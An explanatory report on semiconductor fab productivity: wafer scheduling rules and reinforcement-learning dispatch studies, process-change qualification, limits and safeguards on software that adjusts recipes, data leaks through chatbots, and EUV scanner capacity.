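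A more tolerant mask can increase monthly chip output by raising yield. If a pattern that prints badly ruins 2% of the reference factory's dies, a mask that fixes the problem raises output from 270,000 to about 275,500 good dies a month for as long as the factory makes that chip. The factory gets this gain only if engineers use the extra computing power to improve the mask, not only to finish it sooner. If the dose stays the same, the scanners expose wafers at the same speed, so the factory still finishes 10,000 wafers a month.

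## Scheduling wafers through the factory

The reference factory has nearly 1,500 lots of 25 wafers in progress. Whenever a tool becomes free, a person or program has to choose which waiting lot it processes next. Poor choices can leave the bottleneck tool idle while lots wait at other tools.

### Why it is hard to choose the next lot

Because the flow is re-entrant, the lots waiting at one lithography tool may be on their 5th layer or their 70th. Choosing a nearly finished lot completes wafers sooner, while choosing one at an early layer may keep an etching tool from running out of wafers. Either choice changes the queues at later tools, and eventually at the same lithography tool when the lot comes back.

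Some tools process several lots at once. Suppose a furnace holds three lots and runs for four hours. Two lots are waiting, and a third will arrive in an hour. If the furnace starts now, the third lot waits three hours after it arrives and may then run alone. If the furnace starts in an hour, the first two lots lose an hour each, but all three share one run. Waiting is better unless the third lot is delayed, in which case the furnace has sat idle without any benefit.

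Some steps have to follow each other within a short time limit, because a freshly cleaned surface can corrode or react with air. If a lot misses the limit, it usually has to repeat the earlier step. The fab therefore shouldn't clean a lot until it is fairly sure that a furnace will be free in time for the next step. Even then, a tool failure can disrupt the plan.

A factory cannot check every possible schedule, since 20 lots at a single tool can run in about 2.4 billion billion orders. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* that even the simplest textbook version of the scheduling problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method always finds the best schedule in a reasonable time as the problem grows. They add that a schedule that takes hours to compute would be out of date within minutes.

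### Why busy tools have long queues

Little's law connects the number of wafers in a factory with its output:

**wafers in progress = wafers finished per month × cycle time in months**

For the reference factory, this is 10,000 × 3.7 = 37,000. The law holds for the averages of any factory in a steady state, whatever its schedule. If the bottleneck tool is already running at full capacity, starting more wafers can't raise output, so it only lengthens the cycle time.

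Kingman's approximation estimates how long lots wait at a single tool:

**average wait ≈ V × u/(1 − u) × processing time**

Here u is the utilisation, the share of its available time that the tool spends processing. V is a variability factor, the average of one number for the times between lot arrivals and another for the processing times, including interruptions from breakdowns. Each number is the variance divided by the square of the mean. If lots arrived at equal intervals and always took equally long to process, V would be zero and no lot would wait.

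| Utilisation | V | Average wait, if processing takes one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 9 hours |
| 95% | 1 | 19 hours |
| 95% | 0.5 | 9.5 hours |
| 98% | 1 | 49 hours |

A fab that raised its bottleneck tool from 90% to 95% utilization would finish 5.6% more wafers, but the wait at that tool would more than double. If better scheduling also halved V, the wait would be almost the same as it was at 90%. In the reference factory, output would rise from 270,000 to 285,000 good dies a month.

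Only a fab that has been limiting the use of its bottleneck tool to keep queues short can get that gain. A fab that already runs the tool at 98% can gain at most 2%, though a lower V would still shorten its queues.

Halving V is also difficult. If arrivals and processing each contribute a value of 1, even making arrivals perfectly regular would only reduce V from 1 to 0.5. The remaining variability comes largely from the tools. In *Comparison Study to Evaluate the Relationship Between Equipment Uptime Variability Metrics*, Keith, Anvar and Arturo (2024) used simulations to look for the measure of irregular uptime that most closely tracks cycle time.

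Kingman's approximation covers one tool, but most fabs have several of each type. For ten interchangeable tools sharing one queue at 95% utilisation with V = 1, a standard extension gives a wait of 1.7 hours. If each lot can run on just one of the ten, the wait goes back up to 19 hours. Real fabs are somewhere in between, because engineers approve each tool only for certain operations. Approving one more tool for a crowded operation may therefore help more than any reordering of the queue.

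### Rules and their surprises

Most fabs use dispatching rules, which rank the waiting lots by a simple formula. Stöckermann and colleagues compared five of these rules on two public factory models. Minifab has 5 machines and a route of 6 steps. SMT2020 is much closer to a real fab, with more than 1,000 machines and more than 500 operations. Each column in the table is scaled so that its highest value is 100, and lateness is the total time by which lots miss their due dates.

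| The rule picks the lot with | Minifab: wafers | Minifab: lateness | SMT2020: wafers | SMT2020: lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the earliest arrival (first-in-first-out) | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| the shortest next step | 98.8 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 100.0 |
| the least processing left | 100.0 | 61.5 | 81.8 | 87.8 |
| the earliest due date | 99.2 | 73.5 | 91.3 | 25.3 |
| the least time to its due date relative to the time it still needs (critical ratio) | 99.5 | 68.2 | 98.3 | 2.4 |

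A scheduling rule that works well on a small factory model can do badly on a large one. Picking the lot with the least processing left is the best rule on the small model, Minifab, but nearly the worst on the large one, SMT2020. Picking the lot with the shortest next step does slightly better than first-in-first-out on Minifab but finishes 21% fewer wafers on SMT2020, probably because newly arrived lots with short steps keep going ahead of lots with long ones, which pile up in the middle of the line.

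Working fabs usually combine rules. In SMT2020, for instance, lots close to a waiting limit go first, then urgent orders, then lots that suit the tool's current setup. The rules in the table only break ties.

### Computing a schedule

Mathematical optimisation plans ahead instead of ranking the queue each time. The program treats the start time of every lot as an unknown and looks for the values that give the lowest total waiting time or lateness. For each pair of lots that need the same tool, it has to satisfy one of two conditions:

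**start of B ≥ finish of A, or start of A ≥ finish of B**

A waiting limit adds another condition, such as requiring the furnace step to start within, say, four hours of the end of the cleaning step. With 50 lots at one tool, there are 1,225 pairs of lots, and each pair requires a choice of which lot goes first. A good solver can rule out huge groups of schedules without examining each one, but scheduling a whole fab is still far too large a problem to solve exactly.

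Fabs split the scheduling problem into parts. At a Seagate plant in Northern Ireland, one program plans the flow of lots for the next two to four weeks in four-hour blocks (Wallace and Potter, 2025, *Autonomous production planning with Flex Planner & Spotlight*). Another sets priorities for lots across several steps, and a third works out the exact order at each group of tools. A companion program suggests actions to the engineers, such as rescheduling maintenance or approving a tool for one more operation.

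The software comes from Flexciton, a British company that sells it as AI. Most of it is mathematical optimisation, which doesn't need to learn from data. Potter is Flexciton's chief executive and Wallace works for Seagate.

### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement learning agent learns its own ranking formula, as in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, a June 2026 study from Politecnico di Milano and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics.

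The state describes the fab at the moment a tool becomes free, using more than 5,000 numbers that cover the lots in each part of the process and the condition of the equipment. The agent's action is to choose a lot, and it gets about 500 more numbers about each candidate. The reward has an immediate part, which penalises long processing times, idle tools and waits that risk corrosion, and a delayed part, which tracks changes in production and equipment use across the whole fab.

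Many agents learn a function Q(s, a), the total future reward they expect after taking action a in state s. Training pushes Q towards

**r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)**

where r is the immediate reward and γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less.

A fab makes thousands of scheduling choices every few hours. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward that arrives 1,000 choices later counts for only 0.004% of its value. If picking the wrong lot today leaves an etching tool without wafers next week, that will have almost no effect on what the agent learns. Raising γ gives later rewards more weight, but it also makes learning less stable. And by next week so many other choices have affected the tool that it is hard to tell which one caused the shortage.

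The Milan researchers made two changes. They compared the state when a lot starts a step with the state when that same step ends, rather than with the state at the next choice, which might concern an unrelated tool across the fab. They also judged choices in groups. For each choice, they calculated

**δ = Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′)**

where s′ is the state when the step ends and V(s′) is the future reward expected from there. So δ is the part of the choice's estimated value that its immediate reward and its outcome don't explain. Training then adjusts Q to make the average δ over a group match the change in the whole fab's performance over the same period, typically six hours.

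It is impossible to tell from one six-hour period which of its thousands of choices improved the result. Over many periods, the kinds of choices that recur in good periods should get higher values. Effects that take weeks to appear still reach the agent only through V(s′), which is itself an estimate. The researchers also acknowledge that the method lacks a firm theoretical basis.

In tests, an agent trained in the standard way, on discounted sequences of choices, had 3.4% lower throughput than first-in-first-out, while one trained with the grouped method had 18.0% higher throughput. Treating every step separately gave a 16.2% gain, so most of the improvement may come from matching each choice with the end of its own step.

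### Results from the Milan simulator

The researchers used 31 scenarios, 21 for training and 10 for testing, in a simulator built on data from a real fab. They ran each test scenario from three random starting points. In offline training, the agents learned from about 7 million recorded choices that a program had made at random. In online training, they practised in the simulator for another 50 shifts and could see the results of their own choices.

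| Policy | Throughput compared with first-in-first-out |
|---|---|
| Random choice | −21.2% ± 3.0 |
| Shortest next step | +13.9% ± 4.1 |
| Best agent after offline training | +18.0% ± 5.3 |
| Worst agent after online training | +16.3% ± 6.5 |
| Best agent after online training | +20.7% ± 5.1 |

In an industry where 1% matters, the best agent achieves a gain of 20.7%, but a one-line rule achieves 13.9%, about two-thirds of that. The best agent therefore beats the rule by about 6% (1.207/1.139), and the same calculation gives 3.6% for the best agent after offline training. Against random choice, the advantage of the agent with the 20.7% gain would be 53%, so the size of the gain depends on the baseline.

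Even the 6% is uncertain. The confidence intervals in the table overlap, but all the policies faced the same ten scenarios, so the best agent might still have beaten the simple rule by a little in each. A paired test could detect such a consistent difference, but the study reports paired tests only between versions of its own agents, not between the best agent and the simple rule.

The offline agents may also have partly rediscovered that rule, since their reward penalised long processing times. The online agents' additional training did not include this penalty, but they started from agents trained offline.

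The delayed reward measures production by the number of steps that wafers complete, called moves, rather than by the number of finished wafers. If the reported throughput does the same, it favours policies that do the quick steps first. A tool can complete six 20-minute steps in the time it takes to do one two-hour step, but a wafer that needs the two-hour step can't leave the fab until it's done.

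The tests lasted 90 shifts, about a month if a shift is eight hours, which may have been too short for neglected work to affect the results. Under the best agent, one of the seven sections of the process held 91% more lots than under first-in-first-out, and another held 21% fewer, so some of the gain could come from moving the queue rather than removing it.

### A harder baseline

Stöckermann and colleagues, most of them at Infineon or the University of Klagenfurt, tested two kinds of reinforcement learning on Minifab, SMT2020 and data from a real fab. The real fab has over 1,000 machines and more than ten times as many products as SMT2020. Its dispatching rules are the hardest to beat, because experts have tuned them for each group of tools.

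One method, proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the agent many times during a simulated run, which requires working out which choices led to which results. It improved scheduling only in Minifab, where a wafer takes a few days. The other, an evolution strategy, does not need to trace results to individual choices. It makes many slightly different copies of the agent's neural network, runs the factory with each copy for several simulated weeks, scores each on the final result, and builds the next generation from the best ones. This takes a lot of computing but can run on many processors at once.

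On the real fab's data, the evolution strategy raised throughput by up to 1% and cut lateness by up to 4%. On the public models, it cut lateness by more than 10% and raised throughput by several per cent. Part of the throughput gain on SMT2020 again comes from the choice of baseline. The researchers compared the agent with the critical-ratio rule because that rule had the least lateness, but first-in-first-out finishes 1.7% more wafers, so an agent with a 1.7% gain would only match first-in-first-out.

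The 1% is the most believable of these simulated figures, because it is a gain over rules that a working fab actually uses. It would give the reference factory 2,700 more good dies a month. The method may be able to do better, since the agent controlled only some groups of tools and the gains generally grew when it controlled more. But the 1% is also a best case. When the researchers tested an agent on different mixes of products, on each measure at least one mix did slightly worse than under the existing rules.

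Other research is difficult to compare. Stöckermann and colleagues found 23 relevant studies, and in most of them the researchers used a factory model they had made themselves.

### Why a simulated gain may disappear

An agent trained in a simulator will exploit the simulator's errors. The fab behind the Milan study has several buildings, and moving lots between them takes time. Suppose a transfer takes 10 minutes in the simulator but 30 in the real fab. The agent learns to send a lot 10 minutes before the bottleneck tool becomes free, so the real tool sits idle for 20 minutes until the lot arrives. If this happens three times a day, the tool loses an hour, or about 4% of its time. A simpler policy that kept a few spare lots at the tool would avoid this loss.

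The data may not be typical either. The Milan study had about a month of production records, which can't include many rare breakdowns or big changes in demand. Seagate's planning model predicted the number of steps the fab would complete to within 10%. That is accurate enough for planning, but the error is large compared with a gain of 1%. Comparing two policies in the same simulator helps, because some of the errors affect both equally.

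People also depart from the schedule. Semiconductor Engineering's *Using ML For Improved Fab Scheduling* reports that human dispatchers at Seagate favoured nearby tools. This makes sense for someone who has to carry the lots, but few simulators include this preference.

### What working fabs report

The best public evidence from live production comes from Flexciton's customers, and Flexciton's staff helped write most of it. This evidence is about mathematical optimisation rather than reinforcement learning.

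Seagate's plant makes read-write heads for hard drives, not chips, but it processes wafers in much the same way and has the same re-entrant flow. *Advanced Production Scheduling in a Seagate Technology Wafer Fab* (Kopanos, Xenos and colleagues, 2020) describes Flexciton's first test, a sound comparison of its optimiser with the scheduler Seagate was already using, on nine sets of past data from the plant's measuring tools. A proof of concept then improved efficiency by 10%, according to Fortune's *This startup could help ease the semiconductor shortage* (2021). Tina O'Donnell of Seagate said that even half that improvement across the whole fab would be a step change.

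Later figures are in the same range. *Deployment of an Advanced A.I. Scheduler at Photolithography* (Moss, Xenos and O'Donnell, 2022) reports 9.4% more throughput on one group of lithography tools and 4.3% less queueing. Semiconductor Engineering cites a claim of 8.7% more throughput for the whole fab. An older article in Semiconductor Digest describes a different scheduler that increased the number of wafers leaving the lithography area by just over 2% in production fabs.

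Cleaning and furnace steps offer a rare comparison between a simulation and a live result. Potter (2022) reported 22% fewer batches, 29% fewer breaches of waiting limits and 11% less queueing in a simulation, probably of a Florida fab owned by the Japanese chipmaker Renesas. *Deploying an Advanced A.I. Diffusion Scheduler at a Renesas Fab* (Adamson, Maguire and colleagues, 2023) reported that the cleaning step ran 20% fewer batches, and that the batches were 36% larger, after the software went live at the Florida fab. If both papers describe the same fab, the simulated drop in batches was close to the live one. The live figures also imply that the cleaning step handled about 9% more wafers, so the fab may have been busier, which makes batches easier to fill.

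The newest Seagate results are harder to interpret. Wallace and Potter report that cycle time improved by at least 8% after the planning software took over in late 2024, while the number of wafers in progress rose by about 16%. By Little's law, if cycle time really fell by 8%, output must have risen by about 26% (1.16/0.92), but they don't claim such an increase. More likely, cycle time was 8% lower than they would have expected with so many wafers in the fab, which is still a useful gain. Their slides also give two different figures, 10% and 70%, for the fall in the number of lots more than a week behind plan.

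All of these compare a fab before and after a change, but other things can change in the meantime, including products, tools and demand. Alternating between periods with and without the software would be more convincing, but small gains would take years to detect. Suppose a fab's monthly output varies at random with a standard deviation of 3%. A gain of 6% would equal two standard errors after two months with the software and two without, plus the time the fab needs to settle after each switch. A gain of 1% would take 72 months of each, or 12 years. For improvements as small as the one Stöckermann and colleagues found, a fab has little choice but to rely on simulation.

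## Approving changes that software makes to production

A better recipe or scheduling rule doesn't increase chip output until the fab approves it for production. Approval can take months for any change that might alter the finished chip, because engineers have to find out what else the change affects.

### From proposal to release

NXP's *Change management and customer communication* describes how the company, a large Dutch chipmaker, approves changes. Someone requests a change, and a Change Board of senior engineers, managers and quality staff considers what it could affect. Once the board accepts a test plan, engineers run the tests and report the results, and the change goes ahead only if the board approves it. Few companies publish even this much, and *General Process Change Qualification framework for Wafer Fabrication* (Nair and Chin, 2019) notes that outsiders know little about how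 fabs qualify a change, meaning how they show that the chips still meet their requirements.

The trial is usually a split-lot experiment, like those used to confirm the cause of lost yield. In one checklist, the American chipmaker onsemi asks for electrical data from three qualification lots and one control lot.

Then come the reliability tests, which look for chips that work at first but fail early. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), a standard from the industry's main standards body, suggests testing 77 chips from each of three lots, 231 in all. If none fails, the fab can be 90% confident that at most 1% of its chips would. The reasoning is that if 1% were faulty, the chance of 231 passes in a row would be

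**0.99²³¹ ≈ 0.098**

This test can miss a low failure rate. If the change made one chip in a thousand fail, all 231 sampled chips would still pass 79% of the time, and the reference factory would ship about 270 faulty chips a month. JEDEC acknowledges that estimating a failure rate usually takes larger samples.

Engineers can't wait years for chips to wear out, so they heat them. A common test runs them for 1,000 hours, or six weeks, at 125 °C. For many wear mechanisms, heat speeds up failure by a factor of

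**exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]**

where the temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy barrier of the mechanism. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 125 °C equals about 78,000 hours at 55 °C, or nearly nine years. Testing at 139 °C would halve the time, but too much heat causes failures that would never happen in use, and JEDEC warns against test conditions that do this.

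NXP gives customers 90 days' notice of any change that could affect a product's form, function, quality or reliability, and treats 30 days without a reply as acceptance. The wait can be longer. onsemi's *Final Product/Process Change Notification* (2023), about making a power transistor at a GlobalFoundries fab in New York, scheduled the first shipment for 191 days after the notice, or earlier if the customer approved.

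A cautious fab then releases the change in stages, first on one tool and later on the others. Three trial lots are too few to reveal a yield loss of 2 percentage points. In the reference factory, one of the four tools would process 2,500 wafers a month, enough to reveal a much smaller loss once those wafers reach electrical test.

### What late discovery costs

Suppose the reference factory changes a step halfway through its 16-week route, on all tools at once, and the change ruins every wafer without any measurement showing it. The first bad wafers reach electrical test eight weeks later. By then about 18,400 wafers have been through the step, and the factory has lost 497,000 good dies, nearly two months' output. If it had tried the change on three lots first, it would have lost about 2,000 dies.

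In January 2019, TSMC discovered a problem with a batch of photoresist only when wafers deviated from their normal yield. A chemical supplier had abnormally treated one component of the batch, which created a foreign polymer that damaged 12 and 16 nm wafers at Fab 14B, according to TSMC (2019). The company expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter and to recover about as much in the next, when it would replace the scrapped wafers. The lasting loss it recorded was smaller, at NT$3.4 billion, or about $110 million.

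The number of wafers involved is unclear. TSMC first estimated 10,000, according to bit-tech's *TSMC warns of £426m hit from Fab 14B yield issue*, and TechPowerUp's *TSMC Revises Financial Outlook, Accounts for January Chemical Contamination and Lost Silicon* (2019) gives a range of 10,000 to 30,000. The true number was probably higher, because even at 30,000 the missing revenue comes to $18,000 a wafer, several times what such wafers sold for.

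Nobody at TSMC intended this process change, and no Change Board had approved it, so the case is evidence about the harm from late detection rather than the quality of approvals. TSMC responded by strengthening inspection during production and tightening its control of incoming materials.

### How much authority software has today

A system has the least authority when it can only advise. The companion program at Seagate's plant that suggests rescheduling maintenance works this way, as do the published failure-analysis agents. Because a person decides, a bad suggestion does little harm unless people stop checking.

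Run-to-run controllers change recipes without case-by-case approval, but only within set limits. If engineers have approved deposition times from 47 to 53 seconds, a controller that calculates 54 has to stop and alert someone. SK hynix has used virtual measurements, which are predicted by machine learning, in this kind of control in production, so machine learning already influences recipes at a leading memory maker.

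A limit on the size of each correction isn't enough, because half-second steps can lengthen a recipe from 50 seconds to 60 in 20 runs. Separate limits on each setting can also allow untested combinations. For example, engineers may have tested a long etch at low power and a short one at high power, but never a long one at high power.

A system with still more authority could change the limits themselves. This is a much bigger step because the trial lots covered only the range within the limits, so processing wafers outside that range is an experiment. No chipmaker has publicly reported letting software change the limits on its own.

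Evidence from industry in general supports the same conclusion. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on agents built around LLMs and similar models. Three-quarters of the systems were prototypes or in early validation, and only eight publications (9.1%) offered evidence oriented towards deployment. The most common uses were helping people, monitoring and process optimisation. Companies don't publish everything they run, so the real share in use may be higher. But the review also found frequent reports of invented facts and unstable outputs, which are good reasons to keep an agent in an advisory role.

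The simplest algorithm, a weighted average, has the most control over recipes. It is easy to trust because engineers can calculate in advance how it will respond to any measurement, which nobody can yet do for an LLM.

### Safeguards and what gets past them

An LLM can draft a process plan with steps that the fab's tools can't run or settings outside the tested range. The plan can also exceed the thermal budget, the amount of heat a wafer can take before its earlier layers change. A feasibility checker compares each plan with written rules. For example, copper wiring tolerates only about 400 °C, so the checker would reject a plan that heats the wafer to 900 °C after the first copper layer.

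Banad and Sharif (2026), in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, argue that rejecting bad plans afterwards isn't enough, because a rejection doesn't change the generator and its next plan is just as likely to fail. They want to build the constraints into the generator, either by having a simulator steer each step of generation or by using a model that can express only feasible designs. In one study of optical devices that they cite, steering with a simulator took about a third as many simulations to reach the target as the best conventional optimisers did.

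How much this matters depends on how long each check takes. If one plan in 20 is feasible and a check takes a tenth of a second, finding a feasible plan takes about two seconds, so the wasted checks don't matter. If each check is a ten-minute simulation, the search takes over three hours. Banad and Sharif also underrate an LLM's ability to learn from a rejection. It can read the reason and revise the plan, much as VPEvolve revised its mask recipes after failed trials. The demonstrations they list are all of masks, optical structures or devices, so the case for building constraints into recipe generators still rests mostly on argument.

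A checker can enforce only written rules, and a plan that satisfies them all can still lead to holes that are etched too wide. Banad and Sharif therefore consider independent qualification compulsory, however a plan was produced. They add that nobody has settled how to qualify a generative system for automotive chips and other high-reliability uses.

Equipment interlocks shut off a machine's gas, power or heat when a reading leaves its safe range, whatever the recipe specifies. They are designed to protect people and the machine, but an etch that runs 10% too long is safe for the chamber and may still ruin the wafer. An interlock can also fail to act if its gauge gives a wrong reading.

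Another safeguard is to test whether the current sensor readings resemble the model's training data, for instance with Hotelling's T² statistic. If they don't, the system hands control to a simpler controller or a person. The test misses changes that don't show up in the readings. For example, when a new batch of chemicals reacts faster than the old one, all the readings can look normal while the model's predictions are wrong.

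Rollback restores the previous version of a recipe or model. It takes seconds if the fab has kept the old version and a record of which wafers ran on the new one. But it can't repair ruined wafers, such as the 18,400 in the eight-week example, and it doesn't immediately restore a chamber whose wall coating has changed.

TSMC's contaminated photoresist would probably have passed all four safeguards. The recipes were the approved ones, nothing would have pushed the tools out of their safe ranges, and a polymer in the resist might not have affected any sensor. There was no software change to undo. Only testing the resist or inspecting the wafers earlier could have caught the problem.

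### Trade secrets and the Samsung leaks

Because chipmakers keep their recipes and yield data secret, each has to train its models mostly on its own data. If a fault occurs once a year in each of 20 fabs, a shared model could learn from 20 examples a year instead of one. Banad and Sharif suggest that consortia could train models with federated data, where each company keeps its data and shares only what its copy of the model has learned. They expect organising the consortia to be harder than developing the technology, which seems right because the companies with the best data have the least to gain.

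ChatGPT created a new way for secrets to leak. In 2023, three employees of Samsung's chip business put confidential material into it, according to CIO Dive. One entered faulty code from a program that downloads measurement data, another entered code for identifying defective equipment, and the third asked for minutes of a recorded meeting. Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident* reports that all three incidents happened within 20 days of Samsung lifting an earlier ban on ChatGPT.

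Samsung first capped prompts at 1,024 bytes, perhaps 25 lines of code. In May it banned such tools, though it later described the ban as temporary (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). At the time, OpenAI could use what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models. None of these reports describes a competitor obtaining the code, so the harm may have been small, but Samsung had no way to get the material back.

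Samsung relaxed the ban gradually. *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'* (Song, 2026) reports that Samsung developed its own model, Gauss, and that by June 2026 its chip division was using Anthropic's Claude and planned to add ChatGPT that month and Google's Gemini by the end of the year. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for all Samsung employees in Korea and listed manufacturing among the planned uses. Samsung is keeping Gauss because it connects to the company's internal systems, a company official told The Korea Times (*Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, 2026).

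SK hynix is more cautious. Song reports that it still restricted external AI agents in June and would begin using them for work unrelated to "national core technologies". The work closest to the wafer will therefore probably be the last to get the strongest outside models, unless developers let chipmakers run those models on their own computers.

### The 2018 shutdown at TSMC

Software can also stop a fab. On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus began spreading through TSMC's computers and production tools in Taiwan. The virus arrived on a new tool and spread because staff made a mistake while installing the tool's software, then connected the tool to the network. TSMC had about 80% of the affected tools working again within two days and expected the incident to reduce the quarter's revenue by about 3% (TSMC, 2018). It eventually lost $85 million. TSMC admits in its annual report that its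 firewalls didn't stop the spread, and says it has since strengthened them and added an automated system that prevents staff from installing unprotected tools.

The incident also changed how fabs buy equipment. Amano, in *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards*, cites a 2018 shutdown at "a major foundry" as an example of what two new standards should prevent. SEMI E187 covers the security of new equipment, including its operating system and network connections. SEMI E188 requires suppliers to keep malware out during delivery, installation and maintenance. E187 became a requirement in purchasing contracts in 2023, according to *Fortifying the Future* by Chung, who works for a company that sells security products to fabs. *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (Administration for Digital Industries and SEMI, 2026) describes the certification scheme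 that Taiwan's government and SEMI now run for the standard.

These defences conflict with using AI to coordinate a whole factory, because a system that adjusts hundreds of tools needs a connection to each one, and the firewalls exist to limit such connections. A sensible compromise is to let the system submit recipe changes through a checker without being able to log in to the tools, although an attacker who controlled it could still send harmful changes that pass the checks.

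### Whether approval is needless delay

Approval arguably wastes time, because harmless changes can wait weeks for a board to meet and the standard reliability sample would miss a fault that affects one chip in a thousand. The next table gives invented but plausible times for a change that needs the full approval procedure at the reference factory, and shows how much time would be saved if AI did the desk work ten times faster.

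| Stage | Weeks now | Weeks with faster desk work |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and risk review | 3 | 0.3 |
| Trial wafers | 16 | 16 |
| Packaging the test chips | 2 | 2 |
| Operating-life test | 6 | 6 |
| Analysis and decision | 2 | 0.2 |
| Customer notice | 13 | 13 |
| **Total** | **42** | **37.5** |

Faster desk work saves about a tenth of the total time. The customer notice period is a better target because it is set by agreement, not by a physical process. If customers accepted the change on the day the results came in, the total would fall to 24.5 weeks. Some would refuse, since they use the notice period to test the new chips in their own products. A capable AI system could also find existing data on similar products, which JEDEC accepts in place of some new tests.

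Suppose a change would raise the reference factory's output of good dies by 1%. Waiting eight weeks for the first trial wafers to reach electrical test would forgo about 5,000 good dies, while releasing a ruinous change everywhere at once would lose 497,000. Skipping the trial is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the change is ruinous is below 1%.

An excellent system might well be that reliable, but the fab would need evidence. By the same arithmetic as for the 231 chips, it would need to see about 230 changes in a row without a ruinous one to be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of the system's changes are ruinous. At 100 changes a year that takes more than two years, and a major update to the model would make much of the record irrelevant. Until then, trials make the risk of letting software propose changes acceptable. If the fab made 100 untested changes in a year, each with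 a 1% risk of being ruinous, it would have a 63% chance of at least one ruinous change.

The delay argument is much stronger for small, familiar adjustments, and fabs already accept it there by letting controllers work within limits. A far more capable system could help most by working out from past wafers which combinations of settings the fab has in effect already tested, so that engineers could widen those limits safely. It would also have to be selective about new ideas, because a hundred trials of three lots each would use 7,500 wafers, about 6% of the reference factory's yearly output, though the fab could sell the good dies from trials that succeed.

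## Limits set by process time, machines and capital

Even with instant approval and perfect scheduling, a fab needs time to process wafers, machines to process them and a building to house the machines. Each of these limits depends partly on physics and partly on engineering work, and AI can mainly speed up the engineering.

### How fast a wafer could go with no waiting

If the reference factory's route has 1,250 steps, 16 weeks averages about 2.2 hours per step, most of it waiting. If handling and processing a lot of 25 wafers takes an average of 45 minutes per step, a lot that never waited would finish in 39 days, or 5.6 weeks. The 45 minutes is an assumption, and published figures usually include the waiting. For example, ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives up to six months from bare wafer to finished chip, which agrees with the upper end of Yinug's estimates.

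Smaller lots could lower the minimum cycle time, because each wafer also waits for the others in its lot. A chamber that processes 10 wafers an hour needs 2.5 hours for a lot of 25 but only half an hour for a lot of 5. The fab would then have five times as many lots to move and schedule, which software and robots could handle. Chemical processes are harder to speed up. A four-hour furnace step will take four hours until engineers develop and qualify a faster recipe.

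Less waiting would mainly speed up learning. In the earlier example of a 20-week learning cycle, faster analysis alone saved 3.6 weeks. If the trial lots also never waited, the cycle would take 6 weeks. A fab can eliminate waiting for a few lots by moving them to the front of every queue, but doing so for all lots would require leaving tools idle until lots arrive.

Approval has a similar minimum time. The process change that took 42 weeks to approve would still need 5.6 weeks for the trial wafers, 2 for packaging, 6 for the operating-life test and half a week for desk work done quickly. That comes to about 14 weeks, even if customers accepted the change at once.

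New machines take longer still. An EUV scanner, the machine that exposes the wafers, arrives more than a year after the order, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Technicians then assemble it, connect it to power, gas and cooling water, align it and run test wafers. If this work took four months, including one month to analyse test results, using AI to do the analysis ten times faster would save 27 days out of more than 16 months.

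### From scanners to finished wafers

When EUV scanners are the bottleneck, a fab's output is

**wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × working hours per month ÷ EUV passes per wafer**

A machine's working hours depend on its availability (the share of time it is fit to run) and on whether a lot is ready for it.

ASML's *Transcript investor call Q1 2026* (2026) gives a throughput of 230 wafers an hour for the upgraded NXE:3800E, its current low-NA machine (NA 0.33). But ASML's product page, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, specifies throughput at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and fabs often use more light to reduce random variation.

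At the rated dose, the scanner takes 15.7 seconds per wafer. If half of that time is exposure and the reference factory uses a dose of 50 millijoules, each pass takes 20.9 seconds, and the scanner handles about 172 wafers an hour. Working 80% of a 730-hour month, it completes about 100,700 passes. With 20 EUV passes per wafer, that is enough for 5,037 finished wafers a month, so two scanners just cover the factory's 10,000.

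| Change, with two scanners | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| None | 10,070 |
| Working time up from 80% to 84% | 10,580 |
| Dose down from 50 to 45 millijoules | 10,750 |
| One EUV pass fewer per wafer | 10,600 |
| Scanners rated at 260 wafers an hour instead of 230 | 11,390 |

Only the last change needs new scanners. Better maintenance and scheduling can raise working time, a more tolerant mask may allow a lower dose, and a redesigned process may need one fewer pass. A capable AI system could help engineers with each of these, and each adds 5 to 7% to output as long as the scanners remain the bottleneck.

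The rated speed of 260 wafers an hour is for a new model, the NXE:3800F, so a fab can't reach it by upgrading its existing machines. ASML's upgrade for existing NXE:3800E machines raises their speed from 220 to 230 wafers an hour (ASML, *Transcript video Q1 2026*, 2026). The NXE:3800F is due in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML had raised the new model's specification from 250 to 260, according to Dolphin Research's summary of ASML's first-quarter results (2026).

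Tom's Hardware says the extra 30 wafers an hour amount to 21,600 more EUV exposures per machine per month, which assumes the machine runs every hour of the month at its rated speed. With the reference factory's dose and working time, the gain is about 13,100 exposures a month, enough for 657 finished wafers.

The upgrade to 230 wafers per hour is small but arrives quickly and takes no extra floor space. Upgrading 23 machines adds as much capacity as one new scanner, which costs roughly $180 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

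### How many scanners ASML can make

ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners, recorded sales of 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Two of the 2024 scanners and four of the 2025 scanners were high-NA machines, which have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55. ASML's capacity plans cover only low-NA machines, so the sales figures to compare with them are 42 in 2024 and 44 in 2025.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Basis |
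|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | sales |
| 2025 | 44 | sales |
| 2026 | about 65 | capacity |
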